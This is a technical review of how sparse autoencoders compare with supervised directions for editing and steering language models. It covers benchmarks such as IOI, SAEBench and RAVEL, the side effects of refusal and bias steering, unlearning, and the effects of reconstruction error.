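Comparing an SAE with a single learned subspace doesn't show what a good dictionary would look like. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built one by hand for a task that was already well understood. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that detect which name occurs twice and other heads, called name movers, that copy the remaining name to the output.

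Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object, the subject (John) and which of the two names comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average $\bar h$:

$$u_{a=v} = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{p:\,a(p)=v} h(p) \;-\; \bar h$$

Here $h(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$, taken from inside the attention heads, and $N_v$ is the number of prompts with that value. The dictionary rebuilds an activation as $\bar h$ plus one vector for each attribute. To change Mary to Mike, a researcher subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's, which adds the difference between the two averages. Simple averages work well here because the three attributes vary independently across the prompts. For other tasks, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by linear regression.

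They then compared this dictionary with SAEs trained on prompts from the task and SAEs trained on ordinary web text. They first tested whether the model could still do the task when they replaced its activations with reconstructions, and whether it failed when they removed the reconstructed part. The supervised dictionary passed. The task-trained SAEs did clearly worse but were usable, and the web-trained SAEs did worse still.

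The second test measured editing. Since an SAE might not have a latent for "Mary", the team let it use any latents it liked. They took the activation $h$ on the original prompt and $h^*$ on a prompt with the desired attribute, then looked for at most $k$ latents to remove or add:

$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\lVert\, h - \sum_{f \in R} z_f\, d_f + \sum_{f \in A} z_f^*\, d_f - h^* \Big\rVert, \qquad |R \cup A| \le k$$

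$R$ contains latents active on the original prompt, and $A$ contains latents active on the other prompt. A greedy search chose both sets separately for each prompt. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same word as when the researchers inserted $h^*$ itself.

Edits with the supervised dictionary, which swap one vector for another, succeeded more than 80% of the time. With two to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits to the subject were hard to judge because the model's prediction often matched the target without any edit.

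Edits with the web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. Edits that large sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction, so they were not precise. The control was a set of SAEs trained on the task with their decoder directions fixed at random values. These did about as well as the web-trained SAEs, so the learned directions gave no measurable advantage for this kind of editing.

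The third test was whether latents had understandable meanings that matched their effects. Both kinds of SAE had many latents for particular names or positions. In the task-trained SAEs, removing every latent without a clear meaning often left much of the model's performance intact, and editing with only the clearly interpretable latents worked nearly as well as choosing from all of them. The web-trained SAEs had latents with similar meanings, but it still took many of them to have an effect.

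### Hidden names and split positions

Makelov and colleagues traced some of the SAEs' trouble to two patterns in what they learn. The first appeared in a name-mover head whose activations encode the names of both the subject and the indirect object. Erasing either name changed the model's preference between them by about the same amount. Yet the SAEs learned many latents for individual indirect objects and very few for subjects, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties.

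The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. To test whether this caused the imbalance, the team shrank the indirect-object part of the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they shrank it, the more subject names the SAEs learned. They call this feature occlusion, where a slightly stronger concept hides a weaker one. Reconstructing the larger component reduces an SAE's error more, regardless of how much the smaller one matters to the model's answer.

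The order of the names showed the opposite problem. It has only two possible values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent responded to a small group of prompts with the same order and no other obvious similarity. Changing the order therefore requires finding all of these latents that are active.

Chance in training doesn't fully explain this over-splitting, because SAEs trained from different starting points or on different data found similar pieces more often than chance would predict. In a simplified model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with enough random latents could also achieve a lower training loss than one with exactly one latent per cluster, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. More training data therefore won't necessarily produce the two latents a person would expect.

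### When SAEs caught up

Editing results improved a great deal within months. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, returned to the same task with better-trained SAEs. The original study had made little effort to tune its SAEs. Makelov used improved training procedures, tried several sparsity penalties, and saved versions of the SAEs throughout training, then chose the versions whose edits came closest to the desired activation. He also tested two newer designs: gated SAEs, which use a separate mechanism to determine whether a latent is active, and TopK SAEs.

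The best SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary while exchanging only two latents, as many changes as the supervised edits make. TopK SAEs generally did best, even when restricted to three active latents, one for each attribute. The study's title describes the SAEs as matching supervised features, but its abstract qualifies this with "almost" for the TopK SAEs. The SAE edits also removed more of the original activation than the supervised edits did, and they did noticeably worse when restricted to latents with clear meanings.

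This is good evidence that the earlier failure came partly from poor tuning. It is weaker evidence for general-purpose dictionaries, because Makelov trained these SAEs only on prompts from the task, where the three attributes account for most of the variation. Although the training used no labels, the selection and editing did. Choosing the best SAE required pairs of prompts that differ in a known attribute, and each edit had access to the activation it was meant to imitate.

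### Three scores in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned tests like these into a standard suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Its version of RAVEL covers cities and Nobel laureates. It selects latents with a mask trained on 7,000 examples to change the target attribute and preserve the others. As a reference, Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS and a mask together, and this combination scored 0.87.

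Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. It automates SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Suppose a probe learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It will rely partly on gender, so it might get only 65% right on a balanced set, where a probe trained on profession alone gets 95%. Zeroing the 20 latents most closely tied to gender then raises the first probe to 77%. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

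$$\text{SCR} = \frac{0.77 - 0.65}{0.95 - 0.65} = 0.4$$

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. If zeroing the latents for "dentist" lowers a dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and lowers the accuracy of probes for other professions by an average of 5, the score is the difference, 0.25. Both SCR and TPP measure what a probe can read from the edited activation, without running the rest of the language model. A good score therefore doesn't establish that an edit would change the model's intended behaviour without affecting related behaviour.

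Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents together in a hierarchy, did best on all three scores at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other designs got worse at SCR as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split concepts into smaller pieces or fold a general concept into more specific latents (absorption). RAVEL and TPP scores were better for SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token, far more than researchers normally use.

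### Can these scores be trusted?

Chanin checked six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) and recommended abandoning SCR and TPP. One problem is noise, which Chanin measured by scoring the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents zeroed, TPP averaged 0.094, but two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.083 before anyone could be confident that one was better.

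SCR and TPP also have a more basic fault. When 500 latents were zeroed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so the SAEs scored higher before training than after it. With 10 latents zeroed, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs that Chanin followed.

Chanin then created artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, so that an SAE's recovery of those directions could be measured. At 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got a higher SCR than a perfect dictionary. The rank correlation between SCR and the accuracy of the learned directions was 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 at 500 latents. For TPP at 10 latents, it was −0.03. Real language models may not resemble the artificial data, but it is hard to defend a precision score that is lower for a perfect dictionary than for some trained SAEs. SAEBench's SCR and TPP results are therefore poor grounds for preferring any SAE design, including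 the Matryoshka SAEs, over another.

RAVEL was much more repeatable. Its overall score varied by only about 0.2% between runs, so even a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is probably real. Chanin couldn't check it against known directions, because RAVEL needs a real language model that knows facts about cities and people, so it is less certain whether the score tracks the quality of a dictionary.

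The Gemma Scope SAE, with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.706 on RAVEL in these runs. Its cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. If doing nothing scores about 0.5 and the supervised reference scores 0.87, this SAE is a little more than halfway between them. The comparison is rough because the reference comes from a separate study, but this result is a clearer success than the SAE scores of 2024.

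Some of that success may come from the mask. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs at causal editing. Makelov and colleagues found something similar earlier with frozen random decoders. A mask trained on thousands of labelled edits can choose a useful combination from many directions even if none of them represents the attribute on its own. Reporting a random dictionary's score alongside each SAE's would show how much the learned directions add.

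### Larger models and other variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), contains the broadest comparison of DAS with SAEs. It uses masks to select from neurons and from the latents of public SAEs, while DAS learns its own directions. Its RAVEL test covers three attributes of cities, and half of the questions are about the attribute the edit should change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

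| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent, country, language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent, country, language |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85, 67, 70 | 83, 64, 70 |
| Neurons | 71, 65, 58 | 80, 59, 64 |
| SAE latents | 72, 56, 59 | 72, 57, 57 |
| Whole activation | 62, 57, 56 | 62, 53, 57 |

DAS scored highest in every column. SAE latents scored one point higher than neurons on two of the Gemma attributes and lower in every other column, by as much as nine points. For country, SAE latents scored about the same as copying the whole activation, which isn't designed to be selective.

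The pattern also holds beyond facts about cities. In one test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the edit should change only which position in the list holds the answer. On Gemma-2-2B, edits using DAS succeeded 93% of the time at its best layer, compared with 84% for neurons and 65% for SAE latents.

Supervised methods may be able to do better than DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team made significant gains on the same benchmark with low-dimensional and nonlinear transformations of the activations.

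### Do human-chosen attributes favour supervision?

People chose every attribute in these tests, and the model may use different categories. For example, an SAE could have a latent for East Asian capitals that reflects the model's own categories but is awkward to use for changing only a city's country. Makelov and colleagues accept that their evaluation risks judging SAEs by a task they are not suited to.

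The tests partly allow for this, since none requires one latent per attribute and a mask can combine as many latents as needed. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE whose latents spanned the subspaces found by DAS could match DAS's score, whatever the individual latents meant. The human attribute is also the right target for someone who wants to change the country a model associates with a city. A low score counts less against an SAE if the aim is to discover which categories the model uses.

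DAS has a built-in advantage because it trains new directions on the same kind of edit that the benchmark scores, so Mueller and colleagues call its lead unsurprising. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is more informative, because the same kind of mask selects both and nobody designed neurons to match human attributes. If human-chosen attributes were the main obstacle for SAEs, they should lower neurons' scores too. SAEs are supposed to improve on neurons by separating mixed concepts, but in these tests they mostly didn't.

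Supervision also failed when the chosen variable was a poor fit for the model. Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step that people learn at school for two-digit addition. On Gemma-2-2B, every method performed at chance, and at the best layer DAS got 35%, below the SAE's 44%. On Llama-3.1-8B, DAS reached 65% and the SAE 55%, which they regard as only faint signs of success. The models may add without a carry step, or may store it in a form that no linear method can isolate.

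## What else in the model's behaviour changes?

An edit that makes the model place Paris in Japan, without changing the language it associates with the city, could still make the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to refuse a harmless request. RAVEL and similar tests would miss this because they only measure effects on other attributes of the same entity. To find wider side effects, researchers test the steered model on tasks unrelated to the target.

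Researchers mostly test general accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They check fluency by having another model grade the text or by counting repeated phrases. They test whether the model has started to refuse too much by giving it harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They also ask it about unrelated topics to see whether its opinions have shifted.

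### Comparing methods at the same effect

A weak edit has few side effects because it has little effect overall. In AXBENCH, replies followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, so a method tested at a low strength can look safer than it is. Testing methods at the same strength setting doesn't solve this, because vectors differ in length and later layers may be more sensitive to one direction than to another.

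The usual solution is a trade-off curve. At each strength $\alpha$, a researcher measures the intended benefit $B(\alpha)$ and some cost $K(\alpha)$, such as points lost on MMLU, and plots one against the other. To compare two methods, they choose strengths that give the same benefit and compare the costs:

$$B_1(\alpha_1) = B_2(\alpha_2), \qquad K_1(\alpha_1) \ \text{against}\ K_2(\alpha_2)$$

If one method does less harm to the model's other behaviour at every level of the intended effect, it is the better choice. If one does less harm for small effects and the other for large ones, the choice depends on how large an effect someone needs.

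### A refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured points on such a curve in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests more often. They looked for candidates among the fewer than 100 latents that were active during a single refusal, and tested them on 250 prompts. Latent 22373 increased refusals the most.

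They compared clamping this latent with a system prompt advising the model to consider safety, and with attention steering, which made 64 of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
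| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Both clamp values had side effects. At 10, the model refused 32 points more of the harmful prompts but also 35 points more of the harmless ones, and it lost 10 points on MMLU. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by only 5 points, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by 28 points and scores fell by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The resulting MMLU score of 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steered model chose option C much more often than the others.

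Attention steering and clamping the latent at 10 produced almost the same rate of useful refusals, so their side effects can be compared directly. The latent caused fewer needless refusals, and accuracy was about the same. The system prompt barely reduced accuracy, but it also produced far fewer useful refusals. Comparing it fairly with the latent would require a lower clamp value at which the latent also brought refusals to about 70%. The experiment did not include a supervised refusal vector.

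O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its loss of accuracy. Amplifying a latent unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, could lower accuracy even more, and in one reply the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

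The cause is still unknown, but the form of the edit may be part of it. Clamping a latent to a high value adds nearly the same vector at every token, including those in a maths problem, so the later layers receive activations that rarely occur otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues also chose the latent that raised refusals most, without considering its side effects. They chose it from a fairly small dictionary of 24,576 latents, and suggest that a larger dictionary might offer more precise ones.

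### Bias and opinions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a test of 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology. The team added each latent's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 latents, accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of a latent's maximum activation, as in the earlier work on the same model, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which used a strength of ten, was well outside that range.

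Staying within this range preserved the model's knowledge but still changed how much it relied on stereotypes. The team measured this with BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age and disability. Moving a "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The unintended change in age bias was therefore larger than the change in gender bias, which rose even though the latent's name might suggest it would fall.

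The political latents behaved similarly. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A latent about immigration raised that share by only 3.9 points.

This may reflect a correlation in the training data rather than a fault in the dictionary. People who oppose abortion are more likely to favour restricting immigration, at least in American politics, and a model trained on what they write would learn the connection. A difference of means computed from anti-abortion texts could easily pick it up too. In a small additional experiment, Anthropic found that prompts about these topics had off-target effects comparable to those of the latents, which fits this explanation.

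Two latents did better. Raising one for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Raising the other, for neutrality, reduced all nine kinds of bias, with perhaps a slight loss of accuracy. These results are somewhat noisy because the team estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. All the tests were also multiple-choice, so they would miss most damage to longer replies.

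The refusal study and the bias study used different models, dictionaries and units of strength, so their apparently different findings on whether a safe range exists don't contradict each other. The bias study also measured shifts in answers to opinion questions, which a small change in probabilities can produce, while getting a model to refuse a request it would otherwise answer may take a much larger change.

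### Editing only where the latent is active

The best-known favourable case for SAEs is *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024). The company Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which look for bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. The model kept using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, although the tests were not supposed to contain them. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents that detect regular expressions to steer the model away from writing them. They report that this beat the alternatives, including probes and steering vectors trained on labelled examples, across the trade-off curve.

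*Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses why the SAE won. Benchify had already tried improving the prompt and having a second model rewrite the code. The instructions were long, and fixing one problem in the prompt led to others. The supervised methods were at a disadvantage because it was hard to collect examples that isolated the use of regular expressions from everything else in the code.

Marks gives about a 30% chance that the team was unlucky with its training data, and guesses that someone skilled at generating examples could train probes that beat the SAE. He also expects larger models to follow such instructions without any steering. A commenter suggested the simpler alternative of having a program discard any code containing a regular expression, which is easy to detect, and making the model try again. The case therefore shows that SAE steering can have few side effects, but it is weaker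 evidence that the steering was needed.

The edit itself explains much of the low cost. The code measures how active the chosen latents are and shifts the activations by a corresponding amount. A simple version of such a conditional edit is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (c - z_f)\,d_f & \text{if } z_f > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. If the latent never exceeds the threshold during a reply, the model's output is exactly what it would have been without the edit. In the four sets of latents that Duan sampled, the average latent was active at the end of only 0.9% to 1.7% of passages. An edit conditional on a typical latent would therefore leave most tokens alone, whereas the refusal clamp changed nearly all of them.

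A latent's own activation can trigger the edit when the goal is to suppress a concept, because the concept is already present when the edit is needed. Adding a concept this way is harder because its latent is usually inactive before the edit, so the edit needs a different trigger. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering towards refusal only when a separate classifier's result is uncertain about whether a prompt is safe.

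Conditional edits don't require an SAE, because a probe can supply the condition. In AXBENCH, probes detected concepts better than SAE latents did. Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed conditional edits for supervised vectors in 2024, after finding that a constant push along a refusal direction could degrade a model's general performance.

The steering strength can also vary over the course of a reply. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) attributes some unstable and repetitive text, particularly in multi-step reasoning, to steering every token with equal strength. It proposes reducing the strength token by token. This also works with any direction, whether it comes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or from labelled data.

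### Removing a body of knowledge

Conditional edits can still do a lot of damage if the target is broad. Unlearning means removing one area of knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried it with SAEs in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues later included a version of their test in SAEBench. The method finds latents that are active much more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia articles, then clamps them to negative values whenever they activate. To score well, the model must do worse on questions about hazardous biology while keeping its accuracy in other subjects.

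Farrell and colleagues removed some of this knowledge by editing individual latents, with little other damage. To remove more, they had to edit many latents at once, and the side effects were then similar to or worse than those of an existing method that fine-tunes the model, even though the edits were conditional. The selected latents may also respond to text that needs ordinary biology, or to something else that biology texts have in common.

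The negative values may contribute too. Farrell and colleagues found that setting the latents to zero was not enough, but a standard SAE's latents are never negative, so its decoder was never trained to subtract their directions. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained dictionaries that allow negative activations. One latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. *AbsTopK* reports that these dictionaries match or beat the difference of means on steering tasks, so they are an obvious choice for another attempt at unlearning.

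### What do supervised vectors cost?

Supervised vectors also reduce general accuracy when applied strongly enough. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors used differences of means for traits such as sycophancy. Subtracting a trait's vector while the model was answering reduced the trait, but MMLU accuracy fell as the strength rose. Applying the vectors during fine-tuning instead, to stop the model from acquiring the trait, preserved more of its accuracy.

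*Shifting Perspectives* (2025), by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, is the closest supervised counterpart to the bias study on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a vector for each of eight kinds of social bias, using 300 BBQ examples per vector, and tuned the strength on a validation set. The vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third, so much of the gain may be specific to questions like those in the training data. They beat prompting in every comparison and lowered MMLU scores less than the study's three other methods of reducing bias did.

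Siddique and colleagues chose the layer where a linear classifier best separated the examples. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for detection may not be the best for steering, so steering at a different layer might have reduced bias by the same amount with a lower steering strength.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for Claude's "multiple perspectives" latent, because the models and the scoring differ and only the supervised vectors were tuned on BBQ. Anthropic didn't test vectors made from labelled examples. The regular-expression study comes closest to directly comparing the two kinds of direction at equal effect, but it covers only one behaviour, for which good labels were hard to get. There isn't yet good evidence that either kind generally has fewer side effects.

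A simpler way to make such comparisons is to fix the size of the side effect instead of the intended effect. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to signs that the model is addressing someone. They considered only steering strengths at which MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Within that limit, steering Gemma-2-9B-IT changed sycophancy in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons, and random latents at the same strength had no such effect.

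Intervening on the latent for conversational context reduced the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected only from 75% to 74%, while a score for uncritically validating users in moral disputes fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Sun and colleagues found no meaningful loss of instruction-following or conversational quality when they steered against sycophancy. Testing a difference-of-means vector under the same 5% limit would show which direction has the larger effect.

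### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tested whether statistics that take little compute and require no steering can identify the latents with the fewest side effects. The experiment covered 300 latents in each of four models, all with publicly available SAEs.

The outcomes were two measures of how cleanly a latent steers. For each passage $i$, let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average change over $N$ passages. Stability measures whether the changes point the same way:

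$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell})\big|$$

It is 1 if every passage's logits move along the same line. A signed version omits the absolute value, so it also falls when a latent's effect reverses between passages.

Collateral measures how much else moves. Duan took a fixed panel $\mathcal{P}$ of latents in a later layer and counted those whose activation changed by more than 0.05. Dividing the average count by the average size of the change in logits gives the main measure:

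$$\tilde{C}_f = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\{\, j \in \mathcal{P} : |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05 \,\}\big|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta\ell_i \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta u_{ij}$ is the change in later latent $j$ on passage $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

A latent with many close neighbours should disturb more of the later layer. Under the small-push approximation, a later latent $j$ counts towards collateral if $|\alpha\,\nabla\varphi_j(h)\cdot d_f| > 0.05$. Suppose a later latent responds only to the direction of a neighbour $g$ and changes by 0.2 for each unit of push along it. If $d_f$ has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $g$, a push of 1 along $d_f$ moves the later latent by 0.06, which is enough to count. With a similarity of 0.2, it moves by 0.04, which is below the threshold.

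Duan measured this crowding as the average absolute cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbours. A linear regression combined it with other predictors, including the lengths of the latent's encoder and decoder directions, which latents tend to be active with it, and its direct effect on the logits, measured with the logit lens. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for latents left out of the fit, using signed stability and the count of disturbed latents before division.

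| Model | Stability | Disturbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Part of the success on disturbed latents may come from predicting the size of each edit. Decoder directions in the Llama dictionary vary in length, so adding each one once produces edits of different sizes, and larger edits disturb more latents.

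A second test dealt with this better. Duan ranked unused latents by how cleanly the regression predicted they would steer, took groups of 25 to 32 with similar predicted effects from the top and bottom of the ranking, and steered with them on new passages.

In GPT-2 Small, the top group had higher stability than the bottom group (0.61 versus 0.54) and about 13% less collateral for the size of its effect, although the collateral difference was no longer significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia-70M, only stability was clearly better (0.88 versus 0.80). In Llama, collateral was 26% lower but stability was about the same. In Gemma, collateral was only 4% lower and stability was no better.

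No single statistic predicted disturbed latents in every model. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 Small, with a correlation of 0.47, but geometry had almost no predictive value in Pythia. The direct effect on the logits was the best single predictor in Pythia and Llama. When Duan switched Llama to a dictionary four times as large, the regression still worked, but using it to choose latents helped less consistently. Anyone using the method would probably have to steer a few hundred latents first to fit the regression for their own model and dictionary.

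The results also come from very gentle steering, which barely changed the models' predictions. In Gemma, the average KL divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities was about 0.001, where 0 means no change. In GPT-2 Small, the top group's advantage on collateral disappeared when Duan doubled the strength. The main measure also doesn't compare latents at equal effect on a particular behaviour, because it divides by the total change in logits, including unwanted changes. A latent that made many irrelevant words likelier could therefore appear to have few side effects.

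Khan and colleagues found that crowded latents often needed less strength to produce refusals, which might offset some of the extra spillover. A trade-off curve is needed to tell whether a crowded latent causes more spillover than an isolated one when both produce the same number of refusals.

### Would this work for supervised vectors?

Duan tested only SAE latents, but the argument about spillover holds for any direction $v$. Two of the most useful predictors can also be computed for a concept vector. A researcher can measure crowding by comparing the vector with its nearest decoder directions, and can use the logit lens to find its direct effect on the logits. Encoder length and activity on ordinary text have no exact equivalent for a difference of means, although a probe's readings might substitute for activity.

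The regression would still need to be refitted for supervised vectors. Shukla's results suggest that these vectors rarely align with the matching latents, so a rule learned from latents may not hold for them. The spillover from a difference-of-means vector could also depend more on the example texts than on the vector's neighbours in a dictionary. Shukla's vectors for 950 concepts would be enough to test this.

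Predicting side effects is also less useful for supervised vectors. It saves time when someone has to choose among tens of thousands of latents, but a person with labelled data usually has a handful of candidates, perhaps one for each layer and method. They can measure the side effects directly by running MMLU and a set of harmless prompts with each candidate at several strengths.

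## What does the dictionary's reconstruction error do to an edit?

Some side effects of steering with an SAE don't come from the chosen latent at all. An SAE splits every activation into a reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $e$ that it fails to rebuild:

$$h = \hat{h} + e$$

Anyone who edits latents has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error $e$. Supervised vectors don't require this decision, because the researcher adds them to the original activation.

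### Keeping the error or dropping it

If the researcher keeps the error, clamping a latent moves the activation only along that latent's decoder direction, as shown earlier. If they drop it, the model receives

$$h' = \hat{h} + (c - z_f)\,d_f = h - e + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

The term $-e$ is a second, unintended edit. It varies from token to token and remains even when $c = z_f$, which leaves the latent unchanged.

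Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports the effect of reconstruction error for one Gemma Scope SAE. Replacing the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with unedited reconstructions raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. The model goes from being as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens to choosing among 21. The page lists this as 99% of performance preserved, but that percentage is relative to the loss of 12.44 that results from deleting the activations altogether.

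Dropping the reconstruction error produces a KL divergence of 0.10 between the original and new predictions. Duan's gentle steering of the same model produced an average of about 0.001. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Duan edited only one token per passage, but dropping the error can clearly change the predictions more than a small edit does.

The problem is worst in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructions there raised the loss more than reconstructions of attention or feed-forward outputs, although the SAEs left a similar share of variance unexplained. This is probably because the residual stream contains the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so an error there affects more of what later layers use.

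A small change in loss doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction either. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that gave a lower loss than the original activations, even when the method chose the layer without using the true next token. The lower loss means that reconstruction changed the model's predictions, which is a side effect for someone who wants to change only one concept.

Published steering studies handle the error in different ways. Jørgensen and Hansen add it back. Arad and colleagues cite the same Anthropic procedure, but in their formula the decoder's output goes to the model without an error term. The formula may be shorthand for code that restores the error. AXBENCH avoids the issue by adding the decoder direction to the original activation. In SAEBench's RAVEL test, Karvonen and colleagues decode the altered latents and pass the result to the model.

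Two studies can therefore get different scores for the same latent at the same strength. If a study drops the error, its trade-off curve shows degraded output even at zero strength. Comparisons between latents within that study are safer, because every latent starts from the same degraded baseline.

Reconstruction error can distort comparisons between SAEs and supervised methods. An SAE's reconstruction can lose information, such as which language is spoken in a city, before any edit is made. DAS, a supervised method, avoids this loss because it edits the original activation. A useful control is to insert the SAE's reconstruction without any edit and score that too, as Chaudhary and Geiger did.

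Dropping the error is reasonable when testing whether the latents alone carry enough information for a task, as in the sufficiency test by Makelov and colleagues. There is little reason to drop it when steering.

### Why zeroing a latent can leave the concept behind

Keeping the error has a drawback when the goal is to remove a concept, because any part of the concept that the SAE failed to rebuild goes back into the model. Suppose that a concept adds $(10, 0)$ to an activation that is otherwise zero. The SAE's latent for it has the decoder direction $d_f = (0.8, 0.6)$, a fairly good match with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The closest reconstruction this latent can give has $z_f = 8$:

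$$\underbrace{(10,\ 0)}_{h} \;=\; \underbrace{(6.4,\ 4.8)}_{8\,d_f} \;+\; \underbrace{(3.6,\ -4.8)}_{e}$$

Zeroing the latent and keeping the error leaves $(3.6, -4.8)$, which has length 6, so the edit has removed only 40% of the original length of 10. Activations without the concept are still at zero, so a new probe along $(0.6, -0.8)$ would separate the two cases perfectly.

Dropping the error would remove the concept here, but in a real model it would also remove everything else in $e$. A better reconstruction would not necessarily help either. If we add a second latent with direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ and activation 6, the SAE rebuilds the activation exactly, but zeroing the first latent still leaves $(3.6, -4.8)$, which is now in the second latent instead of the error.

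A researcher therefore has to find every latent that carries part of the concept. This is why Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing for two of SAEBench's tests. Steering a few latents can change a model's behavior even when a concept is spread over many, so successful steering is weaker evidence that those latents contain the whole concept.

A concept can also end up in the error because it is too weak to pass a latent's threshold, or because the SAE underestimates its strength. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations.

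Leftovers like these may explain why Eoin Farrell and colleagues had to clamp latents to negative values to remove knowledge of biology. In the example, clamping the latent to −4.5 instead of 0 brings the first coordinate to exactly zero. It also pushes the second coordinate to −7.5, so the activation ends up further from zero than it would if the latent were set to 0. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would no longer detect the concept, but the edit would greatly disturb any layer that uses the second.

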